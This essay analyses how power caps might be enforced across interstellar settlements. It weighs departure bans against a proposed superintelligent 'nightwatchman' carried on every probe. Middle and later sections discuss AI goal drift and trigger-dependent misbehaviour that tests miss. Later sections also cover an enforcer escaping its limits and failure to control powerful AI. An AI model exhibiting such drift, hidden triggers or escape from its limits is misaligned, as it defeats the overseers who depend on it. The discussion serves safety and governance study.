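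This kind of selection needs many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that probes could fly directly to distant targets, leaving as few as two steps between the original civilisation and its furthest colony. In that case, they see no tendency to waste resources.

Sandberg also finds that high speeds need not cost much. By his formula, converting the mass of one solar system with perfect efficiency could send 54,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10^22 stars at 96% of light speed. (He gives a tenth of that amount, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

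Racing becomes more wasteful once everyone has reached the top speed, because each extra probe then gives its owner another chance of arriving first. But the first racers can use up only the solar system's resources, a negligible part of what they hope to win. Large losses would require many rounds of racing, so Hanson's argument for a ban is much stronger if settlers travel in short hops.

Actors may also have good reason to wait voluntarily. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a probe travelling at 81% of light speed would cover a billion light-years about 15 million years sooner than one travelling at 80%. Anyone expecting better engines could therefore benefit from waiting, even for a long time. Sandberg notes that if everyone waits until technology stops improving, the group with the most resources wins. So weaker groups have a reason to launch early and secretly.

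Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, creatures and tribes coordinate only locally and compete for whatever is scarce. A departure ban would be an attempt at much wider coordination while everyone was still close together.

### What a delay costs

Delay would put only a small fraction of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Sandberg's figure for the size of the reachable universe implies a loss of roughly one part in five billion for each year of delay, close to the earlier estimate. A century's delay would lose one part in 50 million, and a million years would lose about 0.02%. Stars also burn fuel while nobody uses their light, but the Milky Way's stars lose only a few trillionths of their potential fusion energy in a year.

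The risk of dying out while confined to one place could easily cause a greater expected loss than cosmic expansion does. If a civilisation confined to the solar system has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each century, its expected loss each year from this risk is about 50 times what it loses to cosmic expansion. A long ban on leaving therefore makes sense only if it prevents more risk than it adds by keeping everybody together.

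Armstrong and Sandberg see dispersal as a rational way to survive. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could devastate a civilisation that occupied only a few stars, and a war could destroy one that occupied a single galaxy. Distant settlements would reduce both risks, especially if they soon moved out of everyone else's reach.

The same settlements would add to the dangers that spread between stars, so a small number might be safest. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, 1,000 settlements would add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk per century. They would also make it very unlikely that a local disaster would kill everyone. This is a good argument for licensing a few refuges early instead of banning every departure.

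### Who controls the exit

A ban on departure would also take away people's freedom to leave. Alibi's *I Need Some Space, Man*, an opinion piece, argues that citizens who can move away are harder to control, so cheap space travel would weaken governments. Armstrong and Sandberg expect oppressed groups as well as criminals to want to escape. A cap is supposed to prevent domination, but enforcing it with a ban on departure could trap people with those who would dominate them.

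People could have a right to leave the solar system without having a right to take whatever they find. A licence could give each group enough resources for a good life at one star while forbidding it to send replicators any further. That condition would be hard to enforce after the group arrived.

A temporary ban might also become permanent, because the government that runs it has a reason to extend it. Hanson has suggested that central governments might forbid interstellar settlement to keep control. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* argues that no government in the solar system could effectively govern colonies beyond the nearest few stars for long. Such a government might prefer to send machines to collect distant resources and bring them home. If it kept those resources, the ban would make it by far the largest holder.

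An expiry date would help only if the administrators could not easily renew the ban. Forethought suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years. This would suit a period in which AI did a century's worth of thinking in a year, but whoever owned the most computers could make the ban expire early.

If a ban ends and everyone may launch on the same day, an actor with more resources than any other could, in Sandberg's model, beat the rest to every destination. The ban would have prevented a head start but not this advantage in resources, which the administrator might have been increasing throughout the ban. To protect a cap, the parties would need to agree on who gets which destinations before the ban expires.

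## Sending the enforcer with each probe

If every probe carried its own enforcer, the enforcer could stop a violation before it happened, so nobody would have to wait for news of it or send ships after the violator. But the enforcer would have to keep the same purpose for millions of years and stay stronger than the people it supervised. To apply a cap, it would also need a rule it could check from one star, because it couldn't see what an actor currently held elsewhere.

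### Keeping the same rules for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about whether anyone would want such institutions.

A rule's wording is easy to preserve, but its meaning is harder because the people who wrote it could not foresee every case. An AI could learn the meaning by discussing many difficult cases with them, and later generations could start up a stored copy of the AI and ask it about new cases. In his essay for Forethought, Will MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

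Stored data decays, but computers can repair it by keeping several copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong when the computer checks it, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would also keep copies far enough apart that one accident could not destroy them all.

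Error correction does not stop an AI from changing as it learns. A new fact or argument might shift the meaning of an idea that its goal depends on, even if every calculation is correct. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions:

- When a case is new or important, start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the facts and ask for its judgment.
- Tell several fresh copies the same facts in different orders. If their answers differ, something other than the facts is influencing them.
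- Reset working systems often to a state that other systems have tested thoroughly.
- Let copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot.
- Inspect the AI's internal calculations for signs of a changed goal.

Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in situations the testers cannot create. For example, an AI might behave badly only after seeing the factors of one enormous number that the testers have no way to factor. To guard against this, an institution could supervise its systems closely whenever they met something unprecedented. If it feared drift enough, it could also forbid troublesome arguments or stop technological progress altogether, but that would mean giving up a lot to keep a rule unchanged.

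Finnveden and his co-authors think they have a solid case that goals can be stored and outside disruption resisted. They are less sure that people can give an AI the right goal and keep it from drifting.

### Treaties that AI enforces

MacAskill applies the same idea to treaties. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AI systems and robots will obey a treaty, and each could verify the other's machines. They wouldn't need a world government. Verification would depend on interpretability, the study of how an AI's internal calculations produce its behaviour. MacAskill thinks future advances could make interpretability good enough for this, at least in principle. He adds that such treaties need not be permanent.

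This could solve a serious problem with power caps. A leading country's promise to stop at 25% is hard to trust once the country is stronger than everyone else. The promise would be much more credible if the country's own army refused to help it go further. But a secret factory could build robots that weren't designed to uphold the treaty, so each side would have to inspect the other's industry as well as its known weapons.

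Settlers around another star would build all their machines after leaving the inspectors behind. Unless an enforcer travelled with the settlers, nothing would make those machines comply with the cap.

### The nightwatchman proposal

The AI Futures Project's space supplement suggests in passing that every probe sent to settle another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing other people's resources. Forethought developed this into a fuller proposal in August 2026. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

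*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal by an AI alignment researcher, mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were working on nearly the same idea in 2022.

Forethought's nightwatchman would enforce three universal rules: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical amounts of suffering. It would work roughly as follows:

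1. Before anyone leaves, people agree on the design and the rules, even if this delays departure. Every probe then carries a nightwatchman. Very slow probes and those that cannot replicate could be exempt, but nobody yet knows where to draw the line.
2. At the destination, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the colony. It watches industry grow and checks each new superintelligence, which must either share its aims or be too weak to interfere.
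3. It audits how the colony uses computers and other resources, or has a trusted delegate do so, and blocks prohibited activities.
4. It lets a probe leave for another star only if the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman. It also stops launches that break any rules against wasteful racing.
5. It may enforce contracts between people at different stars, and perhaps collect taxes for common purposes.
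6. It accepts new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote, and warnings about newly discovered dangers.

The nightwatchman has to be there from the start. If it arrived later, a rogue colony might already be able to outrun or overpower it.

Forethought expects few warnings about new dangers, since scientists will probably have learned most of the relevant physics before anyone leaves. Settlements could build radio telescopes to receive updates, but cosmic expansion would eventually put the most distant settlements out of contact.

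The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. Most future lives might come after that, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under supervision. But the galaxies will take at least 100 billion years to become fully isolated, about ten times the Sun's lifetime. Switching off would also remove the protection against astronomical suffering, because a cruel civilisation could still harm its own people in isolation.

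### Turning a percentage into a local rule

Forethought's three rules do not include a power cap. Adding one is hard because a nightwatchman can count the collectors around its own star, but its information about every other star is years or millennia old.

Suppose a cap limits each actor to 25% of the energy in use. One actor has two settlements ten light-years apart, each using 10 units, while everyone else uses 80 units in total. That actor holds 20% and could add about 6.7 units before reaching the cap.

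Each settlement now asks to add 6 units. Each one's latest news of the other is ten years old and shows it using 10 units. Each nightwatchman calculates that the owner will hold 26 units out of 106, or 24.5%, and approves the request. With both additions, the owner holds 32 units out of 112, or 28.6%, although both nightwatchmen applied the rule correctly.

The enforcers discover the problem ten years later. Each now sees the other settlement using 16 units and cuts its own settlement to 10.7, so the owner's share falls to 21%. After another ten years, each sees room to grow and allows 16 units again. The owner would break the cap every other decade, even though no one had made a mistake.

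More settlements make the error larger. If the owner had spread the same 20 units over ten distant settlements and each had added 6, every nightwatchman would still have calculated 24.5%, but the owner would have held 80 of 160 units, or 50%.

The parties would therefore have to convert the percentage into a rule that needs only local information. They could do this in three ways.

| Local rule | What the nightwatchman must know | Main weakness |
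|---|---|---|
| A fixed region for each owner | Who owns which stars | Owners may later merge or sell |
| A local energy quota | How much energy the owner uses at this star | One settlement's unused quota does not help another |
| A launch allowance | How many probes leave and what allowance each carries | Does not limit growth around a star already settled |

A fixed region is the closest to the idea in the AI 2040 supplement. Everyone would agree on a map before departure, and each nightwatchman would stop its colony from taking stars assigned to somebody else. The nightwatchman would not need news from elsewhere.

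The map would become unreliable once people started to trade. To approve a sale, a nightwatchman would need to know what the buyer had recently bought at other stars. The parties could give each buyer a limited number of permits. But a buyer could present digital copies of the same permit at two stars a thousand light-years apart, and neither seller would find out for a thousand years, so each permit would have to be valid at only one place. The optional contracts could also undermine a cap by letting an actor secure reliable obedience from settlements it did not officially own.

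Quotas are more flexible. In the example, each of the owner's two settlements could have a quota of 13 units. The owner would stay within the cap as long as everyone else used at least 78 units, no matter how old the news was. One settlement could also give part of its quota to the other, provided it reduced its own use before sending the message. Neither settlement could use that part during the ten years the message took to arrive, but the owner's total would never go above 26 units. But the quotas have to be fixed amounts, so they would not rise automatically if the rest of the economy grew.

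A launch allowance must pass from parent to offspring. If every settlement could send out just two probes, the thirtieth generation would contain over a billion settlements. Instead, the original probe might carry permission for 1,000 settlements. It would use one for itself and divide the other 999 among the probes it sent out, so the total could never exceed 1,000.

Each of these rules fixes a division at departure and then protects it, rather than permanently limiting an actor's share of everything. A cap's fairness would therefore depend almost entirely on the allocation people agreed to before they left.

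### How often an enforcer could fail

Forethought wants enforcement to be 100% reliable, defined in a note as an expected number of failures far below one over the whole future. The risk adds up across systems, as it does across settlements that might each start a disaster. If a million independent nightwatchmen each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The table shows how small each system's chance of failing, ε, must be to keep the chance of any failure at 1%.

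| Number of systems | ε needed for a 1% chance of any failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 250 billion (the stars of the Milky Way) | 4 × 10^-14 |
| 4 × 10^20 (the stars of 4.1 billion galaxies) | 2.5 × 10^-23 |

(The last row assumes 100 billion stars per galaxy.) Here ε is the chance that a system fails at any point in its life. If each system instead had a one-in-a-million chance of failing each century, a million systems would average one failure a century for as long as they lasted.

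The smallest figure in the table is more plausible than it seems. Suppose a nightwatchman consists of 17 computers that decide by majority vote, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong on the one occasion that matters. The vote goes wrong only if at least nine computers are wrong together, and the chance of that is about 2.4 × 10^-23. Random hardware faults are therefore manageable.

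Design faults are much harder to guard against, because voting doesn't help if all 17 computers run the same flawed program. If the design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the nightwatchman cannot be more than 99% reliable, however many copies vote. An opponent who found the flaw could exploit it at every star.

Identical enforcers can cooperate more easily. A commenter in the online discussion *Probability of s-risk* compares them to an ant colony, saying that copies with the same values would mostly act alone in their own star systems but could join forces against invading probes.

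Forethought suggests using different designs to reduce the danger of a shared bug, but recognises that more designs mean more chances that one of them is flawed. Suppose there are 100 designs, each used in a hundredth of all settlements and each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one design is flawed is 63%. With a single design, the chance is only 1%, but a flaw would affect every settlement. In both cases, an average of 1% of settlements have a flawed nightwatchman.

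Whether it is safer to give every nightwatchman the same design or to vary the designs depends on the rule they enforce. If one rogue settlement could destroy the universe, a single design would be better, because each additional design adds another chance of a flaw. For a cap, varied designs are better, because a few settlements exceeding their quotas would barely change anyone's total share, whereas a flaw in every nightwatchman could let one actor take everything.

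Combining different designs in each settlement could improve on both. If three designs decide by majority vote and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least two are flawed is about 0.03%. The real chance would probably be higher, because separate teams of programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. A badly written rule would also cause errors in all three.

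### Permanent rules and who may change them

A nightwatchman could lock in bad rules for billions of years. Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government had this power. If the rules were too broad and hard to change, they could prevent moral progress. If they were too narrow, people would find ways around them, and if they were too easy to change, a hostile group might rewrite them.

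Forethought replies that its proposal may be close to the least lock-in that would still avoid catastrophe. Some alternatives would decide far more in advance, such as filling the universe with machines that experience pleasure or letting one wise AI make every important decision. Forethought also wants people to reflect carefully before they adopt a final version.

That reflection could take a long time. A reader in the online discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the supplement as saying that advanced AI might have to work out the precise limits of the supplement's bans on torture and slavery. A quota in watts is much easier to define, but people could still regret its size or how it was allocated, and a nightwatchman would protect an unfair allocation just as reliably as a fair one.

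Updates would allow corrections, but people might disagree about who could issue them, and Forethought leaves open who would vote and how. Distance makes the problem worse. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. A message to the nearest star would take about 17 times as long.

Earth's government might split, with each half sending an update that contradicts the other's. A nightwatchman 50 light-years away could ask which half was legitimate, but the answer would take a century to arrive and would come from the same two rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that separated settlements could store an agreed procedure in advance for resolving their differences. That could work for disputes the founders foresaw.

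Whoever controlled the updates would also control every nightwatchman, and through them every settlement. A rule could require many independent groups to approve each update, so that nobody could seize control by stealing one password. But each additional group with a veto would make it harder to correct a mistake. Rules that nobody could change would remove the danger of someone seizing control through updates, but any mistake in them would be permanent.

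### Surveillance and self-government

A nightwatchman has to detect attempts to build enormously destructive weapons, launch unauthorised probes or disable the nightwatchman. Forethought thinks this might mean watching every large industrial site. It hopes that individuals can keep their privacy and won't have to wear anything like Nick Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that would monitor them constantly.

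Monitoring everyone would be possible in principle. Finnveden and his co-authors consider the extreme case of one AI watching each person. They put the 2022 price of renting enough computing power to match a human brain at about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. They expect cheaper computers and much greater wealth to make this affordable, though they doubt an institution would need to go so far.

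A power cap needs far less surveillance than Forethought's full set of rules, because large collectors and fast launchers are hard to hide and small violations do little harm. Preventing the destruction of the universe could require much more intrusive surveillance. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that people could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately. If they could do it with a small machine, the nightwatchman might have to inspect every laboratory.

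Forethought would let inhabitants govern themselves in every other respect. It also suggests varying the level of surveillance, since a few unpaid taxes matter much less than a universe-destroying experiment. But it acknowledges that permanent supervision is incompatible with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. The investor Peter Thiel has written that outer space offers a limitless possibility of escape from world politics, and the nightwatchman would end that possibility. People born in a settlement would also live under an overseer they never chose and could not remove.

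### An enforcer that breaks the cap

The nightwatchman must be able to defeat everyone else in its settlement. If all the nightwatchmen follow the same instructions, they could count as one actor with military control over every settled star. A cap would then have to either forbid them or exempt the greatest concentration of power.

Supporters could reply that power matters only if its holder can choose how to use it, and that a nightwatchman that can only enforce a short list of rules has no such choice. But this reply works only if the limits on the nightwatchman hold. If they fail, nobody in the settlement is strong enough to stop it.

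Forethought accepts this. It says people should not trust any government today with such power, because technology built to catch terrorists can also find political dissidents. It supports the idea only with strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce nothing beyond the narrow universal rules, and would probably oppose it otherwise.

### What AI research cannot yet guarantee

Researchers cannot yet give those guarantees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists failure to control powerful AI among the main routes to catastrophe on the present course. A nightwatchman that its designers could not control would be especially dangerous, because they would have deliberately made it stronger than everyone around it.

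*AGI and Lock-in* does not fully remove this worry. Its argument needs only human-level AI, and it assumes an institution that starts with uncontested power and can ban better systems. That institution can therefore use slow, expensive methods to check that its AI is loyal. The nightwatchman, however, must be superintelligent, so the people who approve it would be judging a system much more capable than they are. Once it has left, it must also stay ahead of whatever the colony invents.

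No one can yet read an advanced AI's internal calculations well enough to know what it will do in every situation. MacAskill's AI-enforced treaties rely on future progress on this problem. Forethought hopes for provably secure systems, and engineers have proved that some small programs match their specifications, including seL4, the roughly 9,000-line core of an operating system. But such a proof needs a precise specification, and nobody has written one for "astronomical suffering". An AI trained like today's also has billions of learned numbers instead of a few thousand lines of readable code.

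Testing cannot show that the nightwatchman is reliable enough. Testers need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million trials. They would need about 75 trillion to show the reliability that the Milky Way would require, and those trials would have to resemble conditions that the nightwatchman might meet millions of years later.

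People could at least gain experience before anyone leaves the solar system. One suggestion is to let people's resources grow tenfold at a time and look for problems after each increase. Getting from present energy use to the Sun's whole output would take about 13 such steps. If a nightwatchman failed during this period, other systems could still reach it and might stop it.

An enforcer that applied only a cap would be easier to specify, since it would mainly measure energy and count launches. In a comment that Forethought quotes, Avi Parrack suggests that a system of restraint could combine intelligent but provably safe AI with narrow programs. The narrow programs could probably do the counting. But stopping a colony with its own superintelligence would take a system at least as capable, and nobody knows how to make such a system safe.
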